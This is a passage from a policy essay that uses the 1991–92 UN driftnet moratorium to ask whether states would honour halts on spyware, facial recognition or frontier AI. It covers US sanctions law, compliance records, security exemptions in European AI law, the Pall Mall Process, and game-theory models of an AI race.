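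The UN General Assembly (1991) addressed driftnet fishing again in resolution 46/215, adopted without a vote on 20 December 1991. It noted that governments that had reviewed the data had "failed to conclude that this practice has no adverse impact". The Assembly thus placed the burden of proof on the fishing states, which had not shown that the nets were harmless enough. It also regarded its earlier concerns about the nets' impact as confirmed.

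The Assembly now called on states to halve their driftnet fishing effort by 30 June 1992 and to implement a global moratorium fully by 31 December. The final deadline was six months later than before, but the Assembly no longer offered regional exemptions. The new text set no end date or condition for lifting the moratorium, so it worked much like a ban. The text also acknowledged that fishing communities would suffer economically.

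### American trade law

The United States had the patrol ships and customs officers that the UN lacked, and its salmon fishermen complained that nets set for squid also caught salmon. In 1987, two years before the General Assembly acted, Congress told the government to negotiate agreements that would put scientific observers on foreign driftnet vessels, along with satellite transmitters to show where the vessels were fishing.

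A government that had not signed an agreement by 29 June 1989 faced certification under the Pelly Amendment, a US law that lets the president restrict imports from a country whose fishing undermines conservation. Japan signed on 23 June. South Korea and Taiwan missed the deadline, and the United States certified them but imposed no sanctions. Both later reached agreements. The 1990 observer figures came from this programme, so the threat of trade sanctions produced much of the evidence that the General Assembly had asked governments to review.

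In *Japan and Taiwan to quit drift netting*, Tennyson reports that both governments announced in November 1991 that they would stop by the end of 1992. He attributes the decisions to years of international lobbying and recent threats of economic sanctions. The announcements came a few weeks before resolution 46/215, so two of the three main fleets had already accepted the final deadline when the Assembly set it.

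Congress then wrote the UN moratorium into a binding American statute, the High Seas Driftnet Fisheries Enforcement Act, which the president signed on 2 November 1992. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *U.S. Actions Taken on Foreign Large-Scale High Seas Driftnet Fishing* (2016) sets out the procedure:

1. The Secretary of Commerce identifies a country whose vessels or nationals use large-scale driftnets on the high seas.
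2. The Treasury denies that country's driftnet vessels entry to American ports and waters.
3. The president opens consultations within 30 days, seeking an agreement to end the fishing immediately.
4. If the consultations have not succeeded within 90 days, the president must order a ban on imports of the country's fish, fish products and sport fishing equipment. The Treasury has 45 days to apply it.
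5. If the country still has not stopped within six months, or if it retaliates, the Secretary certifies it under the Pelly Amendment. The president may then embargo other products, as far as international trade rules allow.

The fourth step is stricter than the 1987 law. When South Korea and Taiwan missed their deadline in 1989, the president could choose whether to punish them and did not. Under the 1992 Act, the president must ban imports if talks fail, even if he would rather avoid a dispute with an ally. The Act came too late to have caused the 1991 announcements, but it meant that countries going back on them risked an import ban.

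### What happened to the fleets

Japan and Taiwan had suspended driftnetting in the South Pacific by July 1991, before the date the Assembly had set. South Korea capped its North Pacific licences at 160 for 1991, according to a letter from Hee Soo Lee, a Korean official. Each vessel had to display its name and registration number, and crews had to mark their gear. Salem Press' *Great Events from History* reports that South Korea joined Japan and Taiwan in 1991 in agreeing to stop using driftnets in the Pacific.

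NOAA Fisheries reported to Congress on the moratorium every year until a 2023 appropriations law moved the subject into a wider report published every two years, according to its *Annual Driftnet Reports to Congress*. In 2011, 2013 and 2016 the agency described implementation worldwide as "generally successful". Its 2016 report combines North Pacific sightings by the United States, Canada, Japan, Russia, China and Taiwan.

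| Years | Sightings of suspected driftnet vessels | Vessels apprehended |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2002 | 7 | 1 |
| 2003–2005 | 65 | 7 |
| 2006–2008 | 169 | 9 |
| 2009–2012 | 8 | 4 |
| 2013–2016 | 3 | 1 |

These figures only roughly indicate the number of violators, since patrols may sight one vessel several times and miss another. Sightings peaked at 98 in 2006. Japan had begun patrolling the far northwest of the area in the autumn of 2005, and the service was unsure whether driftnetting had increased or the patrols had found boats that were already there. It also thought that crews had learned to avoid detection. Even so, 98 sightings are few compared with the 770 squid vessels of 1988. Neither of the two sightings in 2016 was a clear breach, as one vessel was inside Russia's zone and the other had no net in the water.

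Many of the remaining offenders were vessels that no government claimed. The National Marine Fisheries Service's report for 2011 describes two stateless driftnet vessels. The US Coast Guard seized one, and the other escaped. The agency's report for 2013 describes two squid boats that had claimed Indonesian registration, which Indonesia denied.

Chinese driftnet vessels were an early problem. The US Coast Guard boarded two in May 1993, and that December the US and China agreed on procedures for boarding each other's suspect vessels. By 2016, US sea and air patrols had carried 103 Chinese officials, and the cooperation had led to 18 interdictions and enforcement actions.

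Italy complied less well. In March 1996 the United States identified it under the 1992 Act, and Italy avoided an import ban by agreeing to measures to end the fishing. From that May, Italian exporters of certain fish had to document that the fish had not been caught with large driftnets on the high seas. The requirement lasted until June 2015. By then Italy had certified that its vessels no longer used such nets there, and the United States had received no documented sightings since 2009. Environmental groups still reported large nets on Italian docks and boats.

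The Italian case weakens the argument that compliance depends on legal force, because Italy was also subject to binding EU driftnet rules that a court could enforce. The fisheries service concluded from that court's rulings that member countries' compliance "has not been very good". It attributed this to the difficulty of monitoring small boats that did not fish together.

The largest gap was in the Indian Ocean. In 2009 Iran told the regional tuna commission that 752 of its driftnet vessels were operating outside its own waters, nearly as many as the three Asian squid fleets had in 1988. The Iranian boats were 14 to 33 metres long. It is unclear how many used nets above the limit, but European skippers who saw some of the nets estimated them at 6 to 10 kilometres. Pakistani boats routinely set nets of 10 to 12 kilometres. The commission prohibited large driftnets on the high seas in 2009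 and planned to assess the measure in 2012. It postponed the assessment, and by 2015 its members had still not provided enough information. The United States already barred most Iranian imports, so it could put little pressure on Iran by threatening further trade restrictions.

States carried out the moratorium for the large industrial fleets in the Pacific, which were its main target. The claim that they carried it out elsewhere is doubtful for the Mediterranean and wrong, or at least unproven, for the northern Indian Ocean.

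### The legal and scientific objections

William Burke, Mark Freeberg and Edward Miles argued in 1994 that the resolutions lacked a sound scientific basis and conflicted with the law of the sea. In 1990, Burke, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote about coastal states' powers over high-seas fishing for an FAO collection of legal papers.

The legal argument starts from the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which preserves the freedom to fish on the high seas. States must conserve the stocks and cooperate, but the convention ties conservation measures to the best available scientific evidence. That standard does not easily support a worldwide halt to one kind of gear, regardless of the species or the condition of the stock. The convention was not yet in force when the Assembly acted, though the Assembly relied on its principles.

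The scientific objection also has some force. The observers' count of 1,758 dolphins is alarming, but it does not show that any dolphin population was declining, since that depends on the population's size and how fast it bred. The Assembly considered its concerns confirmed but named no population in decline. The Assembly's defenders could reply that the fishing states agreed by consensus in 1989 to a review of the evidence and then had eighteen months to make their case. That is a fair answer about procedure, but it does not settle whether a limit on nets or seasons would have protected the animals with less harm to fishing communities.

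Hewison (1994), in *The Legally Binding Nature of the Moratorium*, examined whether the halt had become law through international custom, which can create a legal duty where a resolution cannot. A customary rule exists when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it.

By the mid-1990s the first half of that test was largely met in the Pacific. The second half is harder to establish, because a government that stops fishing to protect its exports has not necessarily accepted a legal duty. But there is some evidence that governments did accept one. In 1995 Congress prohibited the United States from entering any fisheries agreement that would prevent full implementation of resolution 46/215, an unusual step for a non-binding resolution. Regional bodies later adopted their own rules, including the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission in 2008.

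Neither answer to Hewison's question weakens the counterexample much. In 1991, before any such custom had time to form, Japan and Taiwan announced that they would stop driftnet fishing.

The UN resolutions contributed to the outcome, although American sanctions were probably necessary too, given that Japan reached its observer agreement six days before a certification deadline. The resolutions set a standard that Japan itself had joined in adopting, which the United States could not easily have produced alone. Washington could therefore present its trade measures as support for a worldwide decision instead of protection for Alaskan salmon. The South Pacific states also used the resolutions, and their markets were too small to give them leverage through trade.

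### What Shelton's comparative study found

*Commitment and Compliance* (Shelton, 2000) includes driftnet fishing in a comparison of non-binding norms across human rights, the environment, arms control, and trade and finance. Its hypothesis was that compliance would depend on the institutional setting, regional diversity, the type of obligation and how specific the obligation was.

Jonathan Blavin's Carnegie Endowment summary, also called *Commitment and Compliance* (1999), covers a November 1999 talk in which Shelton presented preliminary findings from some fifteen cases. She found that states complied better with specific obligations than with vague ones, and gave driftnets as an example of a clear norm with high compliance and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a contrasting example. States also complied more readily when a norm required them to refrain from something than when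 it required them to act, and more readily in common areas than in their domestic affairs. Monitoring, leadership, money and a link to binding law also helped.

The driftnet moratorium had nearly all of these advantages. It called on states to refrain from a practice on the high seas, patrols monitored it, the United States led, and American statutes supplied the binding law. Its one disadvantage on Shelton's list was that the fleets were commercial, and norms aimed at private actors tend to fare worse than norms aimed at states. Governments overcame this through licences. A halt to spyware or facial recognition would also call on states to refrain, but it would directly affect their policing.

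Because so many advantages were present at once, we cannot tell from this case which of them mattered most. The study also covers only norms that participants meant to make a genuine effort to follow. Japan had joined the consensus on the driftnet resolutions, but the Human Rights Council never adopted Kaye's recommendation, so we cannot use the comparison to predict how a call like his would fare.

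### Five features to check elsewhere

The following features made the driftnet moratorium easier to carry out, each with a question that one could ask about another technology.

| Feature | Question to ask | Answer for driftnets |
|---|---|---|
| Visible conduct | Can outsiders detect a breach without the violator's help? | Usually yes: ships and aircraft could spot the vessels and their nets, though small scattered boats often escaped |
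| Few fleets | How many governments must act to stop most of the activity? | Three, for North Pacific squid |
| A dated deadline | On what day must the activity stop if nobody agrees on anything else? | 30 June 1992 at first, then 31 December 1992 |
| A willing enforcer with a large market | Does a state that wants the halt buy enough from the violators to hurt them by refusing? | Yes for Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Italy; no for Iran |
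| No security use | Would the halt take a tool away from armies, police or intelligence services? | No: the US Defense Department even agreed to help locate violators |

The exceptions suggest that compliance is weaker when one of these features is missing. Italy faced the same deadline and the same American market as the Pacific fleets, but its boats were small and dispersed, and violations were still being reported decades later. Iran's fleet was large enough for European crews to notice from their own boats, but the United States had no trade with Iran that it could use as pressure. Neither country had a security reason to keep its nets, so the driftnet case can't show how well a moratorium works when governments themselves want the tool.

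## States' security interest in surveillance

An intelligence service has no use for a driftnet, but it does for spyware and facial recognition. That difference may be enough to explain why states carried out one halt and ignored the others. The argument is easier to test in steps:

1. Governments get intelligence and evidence from surveillance tools, and value them highly.
2. The same governments buy these tools, license their export and write the rules for them.
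3. Secrecy hides much of the harm, and the people harmed have little say in what the government does.
4. A government refuses a halt if it values the tool more than it feels the harm.
5. A moratorium achieves little unless the governments that use and export the tools consent to it.
6. So the governments whose consent a moratorium needs are the least willing to give it.

The conclusion depends on the fourth step, which people who make this argument often leave out. It is also the easiest step to doubt, because it ignores anything a government might get in return, above all restraint by other governments.

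If the argument is right, governments that restrict surveillance tools should mostly restrict other people's.

### What governments want from the tools

Even critics of spyware accept that it has legitimate uses. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, writing as UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, recognised in *Global Regulation of the Counter-Terrorism Spyware Technology Trade* (2023) that police and security agencies use spyware in proper investigations. She thought it unavoidable that governments would spend more on surveillance as terrorists came to rely on digital communications. NSO told a European Parliament committee in June 2022 that states used its Pegasus spyware to target 12,000 to 13,000 people a year.

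Outsiders cannot easily judge how much these operations achieve, because most of the evidence is assurances from agencies and vendors. But governments' purchases suggest that they believe the tools work, which is all the argument requires.

Counts of government buyers differ because they measure different things. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a foreign policy think tank, found that at least 74 governments had contracted with companies for spyware or digital forensics tools between 2011 and 2023. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated in 2023 that more than 80 countries had bought spyware over the previous decade, according to Lawfare. In April 2026 the centre estimated that about 100 countries had access to spyware and other intrusion tools that could be used against British devices, according to Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026).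 Freedom House, which monitors political rights, more cautiously lists 49 governments suspected of having sophisticated spyware or data-extraction technology.

The two British figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because one counts access to a tool and the other counts purchases. Even the lowest of these counts is far above three, the number of governments that ran the North Pacific squid fleets.

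Targets are spread across even more countries. In October 2026 Apple warned users in 99 countries that mercenary spyware had targeted them, and it has now warned users in more than 150 countries in total (Starks, 2026, *Apple notifications alert victims in 99 countries about mercenary spyware infections*). Apple does not say who was responsible, so its figures cannot be used to count buyers.

### Buyer, licensing office and regulator

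Intelligence agencies used to build most of their own tools. Ní Aoláin found that they now get the vast majority from private companies, which makes the state a customer of the industry it regulates. The state where a company is based also decides which foreign governments may buy its tools. Ní Aoláin pointed out that export controls were designed for conventional arms and leave exporting states wide discretion. In *Looking the Other Way* (2026), Human Rights Watch blames EU members, which host many of the exporters, for failing to stop sales to governments that violate human rights.

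Israel is the best documented case of a government using that discretion for diplomacy. NSO needs a licence from the Israeli defence ministry to export Pegasus. In January 2022, Ronen Bergman and Mark Mazzetti reported in the *New York Times Magazine* that Mexico and Panama had moved towards Israel in important UN votes after obtaining Pegasus. They also reported that sales to Arab governments had helped prepare the Abraham Accords of 2020, in which the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain established relations with Israel. Ukraine wanted Pegasus too, but Israel refused to allow the sale for fear of angering Russia.

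A vote that follows a sale does not prove there was a bargain, and a spokesperson for Benjamin Netanyahu, prime minister for most of that period, denied that he had offered the system in exchange for political favours. The refusal to Ukraine is better evidence that foreign policy influenced export decisions, because an official checking only whether the buyer would respect human rights would have had no reason to consider Moscow's reaction. A moratorium on exports would therefore mean Israel giving up a means of influence as well as its companies' sales.

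Other governments also seem to sell surveillance technology for geopolitical influence as well as revenue. Speakers described this in a discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #254 Spyware Accountability in Global South*.

Calling buyer and regulator "the same government" is a simplification, because an interior ministry may want spyware that the foreign ministry would happily give up. The United States had such a split in 2021. The FBI tested Pegasus from late 2020 until mid-2021, and the Commerce Department put NSO on a trade blacklist that November. The argument still holds if security agencies usually win these disputes, or if they never take place. Alexandra Paulus, of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, says that negotiating a code of practice on spyware started new debates within governments (quoted in Panagiotopoulos 2026, *Can the Pall Mall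 Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*).

### Who sees the harm

Ní Aoláin argued that counter-terrorism gives surveillance a "political safe-space", where governments treat ordinary rules as optional. States have never agreed on a definition of terrorism, so each defines the threat for itself and claims the powers to meet it. Domestic laws almost universally exempt counter-terrorism from full scrutiny. Surveillance tools add to the problem because they let officials intrude deeply into people's lives with little chance of detection.

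Legislators can find it hard to learn even basic facts about state surveillance. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract for Graphite, a phone-hacking tool made by the Israeli-founded company Paragon Solutions. Staff of the US Senate's homeland security committee asked for a briefing in December 2025 and again in January 2026, but by 23 July they had received no substantive answer. In a letter to ICE, the committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, asked whether the agency had used Graphite within the United States, how many times and against whom (HSGAC, 2026).

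The courts have not done much better for the people targeted. In an article presented in Citizen Lab's *Civil Society and Access to Justice* (2026), Siena Anstis and Jillian Sprenger see significant progress overall but conclude that individual cases have given targets insufficient remedies. Many targets also live outside the country spying on them and cannot vote there. Freedom House has identified 48 governments that pursue dissidents and refugees abroad, and at least 19 of them use commercial spyware.

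Some victims of surveillance are powerful. Ní Aoláin's list of reported Pegasus targets includes Spain's prime minister and defence minister, and President Macron of France. Donald Tusk, whom Poland's previous government put under surveillance, is now prime minister. In December 2026, he said that NSO "had full access" to what Polish agencies collected with Pegasus, which NSO has long denied. That week, prosecutors said they had charged nine people in connection with the use of Pegasus (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*).

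Poland shows that a change of government can reveal secret harm. It also shows a risk that is missing from the argument, which is that a government buying spyware may expose its own secrets if the vendor can see what its customers collect. National security can then be a reason for restraint, but only towards vendors that the government does not trust.

Being a victim of spyware does not reliably lead a government to act against it. France helped found the main diplomatic effort against spyware abuse, but Spain had not joined by July 2026, an absence Paulus called "striking".

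### How the interest is written into law

Governments have protected their security agencies most openly in the two binding texts on AI they negotiated in Europe. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and regulates others. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU and with more members, opened its convention on AI for signature the same year.

| Provision | What it removes | What still applies |
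|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company operates them | National law and human rights treaties; the Act itself, if the same system also serves ordinary policing |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(h) | Three exceptions to the ban on police use of live remote biometric identification in public: searching for certain victims and missing people, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in listed serious crimes | The ban in all other police cases, and prior authorisation by a court or independent authority except in urgent cases |
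| Council of Europe convention, Article 3(2) | The duty to apply the convention to activities that protect national security interests | The condition that these activities comply with international law, including human rights law |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 3(4) | All matters of national defence | Other international law |

Article 2(3) has the widest effect because it excludes a system from the whole Act, including its prohibitions. For example, an intelligence service that scrapes facial images for a database used exclusively for national security does not break the Act's ban on untargeted scraping. The exclusion also covers any frontier AI system that an army or intelligence service uses only for these purposes.

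The drafting history of the EU's AI Act suggests that governments wanted its exclusions for defence and national security. The European Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only AI for exclusively military purposes. The member states' governments added the other two exclusions during negotiations in the Council of the EU.

Their defence is that the EU's founding treaty leaves national security to each member state, so the Act could not have regulated it. This is partly right. But in 2020, in cases about governments that made telecoms companies retain or hand over customers' data, the EU's highest court ruled that a national security purpose does not by itself exempt a measure from EU law. Without an explicit exclusion, a company that supplied facial recognition to an intelligence service might have had to comply with at least some of the Act.

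The Council of Europe's convention contains one of the few binding references to a moratorium on AI. Article 16(4) requires each party to assess whether certain uses of AI need "a moratorium or ban" because they are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A party that relies on the national security exemption in Article 3(2) need not make this assessment for its intelligence services, though its existing human rights obligations still apply.

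Governments have still accepted some limits on surveillance. Article 5(1)(h) restricts their police, and member states must pass a national law before they can use its exceptions. But governments exempted their intelligence services entirely.

### The American blacklist

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department added four companies, including NSO and the Israeli firm Candiru, to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. The department said foreign governments had used the companies' tools to silence dissidents abroad, according to Arab News. NSO replied that its technology supported American national security by preventing terrorism and crime.

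The listing was the most serious penalty any government had imposed on NSO at that point, and it came from a country whose own police had just tested Pegasus. This seems to count against the security argument, but the listing only makes it harder for NSO to buy American technology. It does not forbid NSO to sell or foreign governments to buy, and it placed no limit on hacking by American agencies. Washington also took care not to offend Israel, saying it was "not taking action against countries or governments" where the companies were based, according to a US statement quoted by JNS, a Jewish news agency.

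The listing may still have had wider effects. Later that month the Israeli business newspaper *Calcalist* reported that Israel had cut the list of countries its companies could sell cyber tools to from 102 to 37, dropping Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Mexico and Morocco, among others. If the report is right, pressure on a few companies led an exporting state to close much of its export market, which no UN recommendation had achieved. Israel kept the right to grant licences, so it could still use them for diplomacy.

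NSO remained on the list in May 2026, but its position in Washington had changed. The company said in the autumn of 2025 that American investors had acquired it, although Michigan Public could not establish its current ownership. David Friedman, once Donald Trump's bankruptcy lawyer and later his ambassador to Israel, became chairman late that year. NSO has made clear that it wants American government customers. In appealing a court order that bars it from hacking WhatsApp, the company said it was "reasonably foreseeable" that an American law enforcement or intelligence agency would use Pegasus.

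The Biden administration had also sanctioned people behind Predator, a rival spyware product made by Intellexa. In December 2025 the Treasury lifted the sanctions on three of them. Two months later, a Greek court convicted one of the three over Predator abuses.

### The executive order and the ICE contract

President Biden's executive order 14093 of March 2023 is the hardest case for the security argument to explain, because it restricted which commercial spyware American agencies could buy. *Prohibition on Use by the United States Government of Commercial Spyware* (2023), the order's text in the Federal Register, opens with the country's "national security and foreign policy interests".

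The order bars agencies from using commercial spyware operationally only if the product poses significant security risks to the US government, or significant risks of improper use by a foreign government or person. Lee, Brown and Ansari (2025), three Democratic members of Congress, quoted this rule in a letter about the ICE contract. Misuse by an American agency is not one of the two grounds, so the order protects Americans from foreign spies and vendors more than it protects anyone from the FBI. Other law covers misuse by American agencies, including the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches.

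*Spy Games*, a briefing for companies by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists further gaps. The order does not cover purchases by state and local police or spyware that the government makes itself. A federal agency may also buy a commercial product once it determines that the risks are not significant.

The ICE contract shows how this worked in practice. ICE signed with Paragon's American subsidiary in September 2024. According to Access Now, the government issued a stop-work order in October, a week after the press reported the contract, while it checked whether the purchase complied. The Trump administration lifted the order in August 2025. By then an American private equity firm had bought Paragon and merged it with REDLattice, an American cybersecurity company.

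Cooper Quintin, a technologist at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, called this an "end run" around the executive order. On this view, the change of owner removed the foreign control that had made Paragon suspect but left the software's capabilities unchanged. If the administration reasoned this way, American ownership could make NSO acceptable too.

The contract closed on 20 January 2026, but in a letter of 1 April ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, told members of Congress that he had approved a spyware tool for use against fentanyl traffickers and foreign terrorist organisations. He had certified that its use complied with the executive order, according to Wyoming Public Media's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026). Lyons did not name the tool, which Access Now describes as Paragon's. The Department of Homeland Security,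 ICE's parent department, says that ICE has no relationship with Paragon or the company that acquired it, but would not say whether ICE could still get Paragon's tools through a third party.

The order delayed a purchase by an American agency for about ten months, contrary to what a strict version of the security argument implies. A later administration applied the same text and let the purchase go ahead. No court or outside body had to agree, because the order left the judgement to the executive branch. On the three scales, the rule was binding on American agencies but delegated very little.

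### Costa Rica

Costa Rica asked for more than any other government that has acted on spyware. Its proposed moratorium would have applied to every government, friendly or hostile.

Costa Rica also had little to lose by asking for a moratorium. It abolished its army in 1948 and hosts no major spyware vendor. Its request is what the security argument would predict, although one small country is not much evidence.

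In March 2023, Costa Rica joined the United States and nine other governments in a statement on countering the misuse of commercial spyware. The signatories promised safeguards on their own use and controls on exports, but did not agree to a halt. The voluntary agreement had 23 signatories by 2025, according to CyberScoop. The group included large intelligence powers, while Costa Rica's call for a halt has produced no comparable coalition.

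### The Pall Mall Process

France and Britain launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to deal with "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", which include spyware, hackers for hire and the trade in software flaws. The process brings together governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups. It does not cover tools that governments develop themselves.

Its first product for governments, *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), is "voluntary and non-binding". Paragraph 8.b asks states to consider the risk of internal repression and serious human rights abuses when they license exports, and to limit each export to a specific user and a lawful purpose. Paragraph 9.a.iii asks them to limit their own use to what is necessary for lawful purposes, such as national security, defence and the investigation of serious crime.

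Most governments that use spyware would say they already meet this second request. The code suggests some more demanding measures, such as independently reviewing government hacking and excluding irresponsible vendors from public contracts. But it often asks states only to explore opportunities for a measure, and it makes all its practices subject to national law. A government could therefore sign the code, keep all its existing tools and continue licensing exports.

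Ní Aoláin objects to the soft wording, and she also told Panagiotopoulos that the process had moved governments from "a denialism of use to an embrace of use". Under the 2019 and 2021 calls, continued sales were unacceptable until safeguards existed, whereas under the code, sales and use are expected to continue while governments improve the safeguards. By defining responsible use, the code may make spyware easier to defend.

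The reply is that a narrow process can achieve something. Paulus credits the founders with choosing a small group of like-minded governments and a limited problem, after larger initiatives on cyber diplomacy had achieved little. Twenty-seven countries had signed the code by July 2026. Israel and India, both home to vendors, did not participate. The code has no way to hold signatories to their promises, and Paulus doubts that governments would accept one. Governments with "less well-resourced militaries and intelligence agencies" in particular regard commercial hacking tools as important to their national security.

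*Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that fourteen governments in the process adopted guidelines for companies on 11 November 2026. Under the guidelines, companies should vet their customers, build in safeguards against misuse, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk. The last of these is the closest the process has come to calling for a halt, but it applies to one customer at a time, and the seller decides when the risk is credible. There are no penalties, and any pressure on companies is supposed to come from the governments that license their exports and are also their customers.

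Participants also disagree about NSO, which critics accuse of using the process to repair its reputation. Amnesty International wants companies with a record like NSO's kept out until they show that they will reform. Other participants would rather include them in the hope that they reform, and experts worry that strict rules could drive the worst vendors underground, according to The Record. Diplomats told Panagiotopoulos that the process would not consult companies under sanctions, so an American decision to lift sanctions can also remove an obstacle to taking part.

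### Limits on whom?

The American and Pall Mall measures mostly limit who may sell spyware and to whom, and none requires a government to stop hacking phones. Costa Rica's proposal would have required that, but nobody has carried it out.

A defender of these measures could say that selective restraint is good policy. If most of the harm comes from reckless vendors and abusive buyers, a government that cares about human rights should restrict them and leave court-supervised police investigations alone. We could then infer little about a government's motives from its selectivity.

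One way to separate the two explanations is to check whether the rules also cover hacking tools that governments make themselves. A journalist whose phone is hacked loses as much privacy whether the software came from a company or a state laboratory. The executive order and the Pall Mall Process both leave out government-made tools, which fits a security motive. But Kaye also left them out in 2019, and he had no intelligence service to protect, so the omission alone is weak evidence of such a motive. The order's concern with misuse by foreigners is stronger evidence, as is the ease with which ICE resumed its contract after Paragon came under American ownership.

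The security argument explains the form of these measures fairly well, but it does less to explain why so few governments supported the UN's calls. If about 100 of the UN's 193 members have access to spyware and similar tools, roughly 90 do not, and those governments would have had no existing capability to give up. Any of them could have sponsored a resolution at the Human Rights Council, yet no government backed a halt for almost three years after Kaye's report.

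Some of these governments may hope to buy spyware later. As Paulus's remark about poorly funded agencies suggests, a halt to private sales would take away a small state's only route to such tools, while the United States could go on building its own. Others may not want to annoy an ally that sells or uses spyware. A government that has never owned spyware also gains no protection by promising not to buy any, since its neighbours can still hack its ministers' phones unless they stop too.

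## What a state gains when others also stop

A joint halt could serve a government better than stopping alone. How much better depends on what it gains from the others' restraint.

Governments call both surveillance and frontier AI matters of national security, but they want different things from each. An interior ministry that monitors its own dissidents learns no more about them when a neighboring country stops its own surveillance. A government racing a rival to build the most capable AI gains directly if the rival stops, because it no longer has to fear falling behind.

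If this difference matters, states should want joint limits on weapons more than on spyware. One test is autonomous weapons, which governments have discussed in Geneva since 2014.

### Why retaliation does not protect human rights

Countries keep many international agreements because they fear retaliation. A country that breaks a trade deal by raising tariffs can expect tariffs on its own exports, and an army that mistreats prisoners puts its own captured soldiers at risk. Louis Henkin, an American international lawyer, pointed out that human rights treaties lack this protection, because one government can hardly deter another from abusing its people by threatening to abuse its own.

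Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a serious breach by one party normally entitles the others to suspend or end the agreement. Article 60(5) makes an exception for provisions in humanitarian treaties that protect people. Without this exception, one government's abuses could release others from duties to their own populations. States can formally complain about each other's human rights records, but none did so under a UN human rights treaty until 2018.

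Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), which covered 166 countries, found that governments often broke the treaties they had ratified, and that ratification sometimes went together with worse conduct. Hathaway explained this partly by noting that other states lose little when a government mistreats its own citizens, so they have little reason to retaliate. Beth Simmons was more optimistic in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), finding that treaties do improve conduct in some countries, mainly where people can use them in court and in domestic politics. Her explanation does not depend on pressure from other states.

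A government can also use a human rights treaty to bind its successors. Andrew Moravcsik argued in *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000) that this was why new democracies were the strongest supporters of a binding European human rights system after the Second World War. The same motive might appeal to Donald Tusk, who was a surveillance target before he became Poland's prime minister. But it depends on fear of the next government, and most governments that buy spyware seem to worry more about losing access to it.

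A state that ignored Kaye's call in 2019 therefore had no retaliation to fear, and one that followed it could expect nothing in return.

### A worked example with two states

Suppose states A and B each choose whether to continue an activity or stop. Each state's payoff is the value it gets from its own activity minus the harm it suffers from the other's. The numbers are invented and measure what the governments want, so a dissident's loss of privacy counts only if it bothers the government.

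For surveillance, suppose a state gains 3 from its own use and loses 1 from the other state's use. The loss is small but not zero because some governments also spy on exiles and officials abroad. Each cell lists A's payoff, then B's.

| Surveillance | B continues | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| **A continues** | 2, 2 | 3, −1 |
| **A stops** | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |

If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and −1 by stopping. If B stops, A gets 3 by continuing and 0 by stopping. So A does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. If both stop, each gets 0, instead of the 2 each gets if both continue. Even a treaty with perfect inspections would fail, because neither government would want to sign it.

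To model a race to build frontier AI, we can keep the value of a state's own activity at +3 but raise the harm from the other state's activity to 5.

| Frontier race | B continues | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| **A continues** | −2, −2 | 3, −5 |
| **A stops** | −5, 3 | 0, 0 |

Both states now prefer a joint pause, at 0 each, to a joint race, at −2 each. But each still does better by continuing, whatever the other does. If B stops, A gets 3 by continuing and 0 by stopping. If B continues, A loses 2 by continuing and 5 by stopping. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

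More generally, let *a* be the value to a state of its own activity and *h* the harm it suffers from the other state's. Continuing adds *a* to a state's payoff whatever the other does, so it continues if *a* is above zero. A joint halt is worth having if *h* is greater than *a*. With *a* at 3 in both cases, a joint halt is worth having in the frontier race, where *h* is 5, but not in surveillance, where *h* is 1.

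States can sometimes escape the dilemma if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each promises to pause for as long as the other does, and to race permanently after a breach. A state that breaches gains 3 once and then loses 2 in every later period. With these numbers, a state does better by keeping its promise if it values each period at least 60% as much as the one before. If a breach goes unnoticed for two periods instead of one, the threshold rises to about 77%. The same threat would not deter a state from resuming surveillance, because a return to joint surveillance would raise both states' payoffs from 0 to 2.

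Now suppose each state believes its own AI development also does it 4 units of harm, for example because it could lose control of its own models. This can be an expected loss, such as a 10% chance of a disaster that would do it 40 units of harm. The value of a state's own activity then falls from +3 to −1.

| Race with a cost to oneself | B continues | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| **A continues** | −6, −6 | −1, −5 |
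| **A stops** | −5, −1 | 0, 0 |

Stopping is now each state's best choice whatever the other does, so neither needs a treaty. But if only A holds this belief, A stops and B keeps racing. A then gets −5, still better than the −6 it would get by racing.

### What the example leaves out

The numbers in the surveillance table apply when governments mostly watch their own people. Another government's spyware on a president's phone does that president's state much more harm. If the harm from the other state's use rises from 1 to 5, the table becomes identical to the one for the frontier race. Governments that spy on each other's leaders could therefore both gain from a joint halt, although each would be tempted to cheat.

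States have occasionally made agreements in which each gains because the other also stops. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. Security researchers observed fewer Chinese intrusions afterwards, although the decline had begun the year before, and American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement. The deal covered something each country could do to the other, but it did not limit political espionage or what either government did to its own citizens.

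The example also treats A and B as equals, but a pause would freeze any lead one of them has. Suppose being held in second place lowers the trailing state's payoff by 3. A joint pause is then worth −3 to it, less than the −2 it gets from a joint race, so it refuses to pause even if it trusts the leading state completely. With more than two states, a pause between the leading two may also let a third catch up.

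The tables also do not distinguish a temporary lead from a permanent one. The threat to resume racing deters a breach only if the cheated state can still catch up. If one period's head start decides the race permanently, the temptation to breach becomes much harder to remove.

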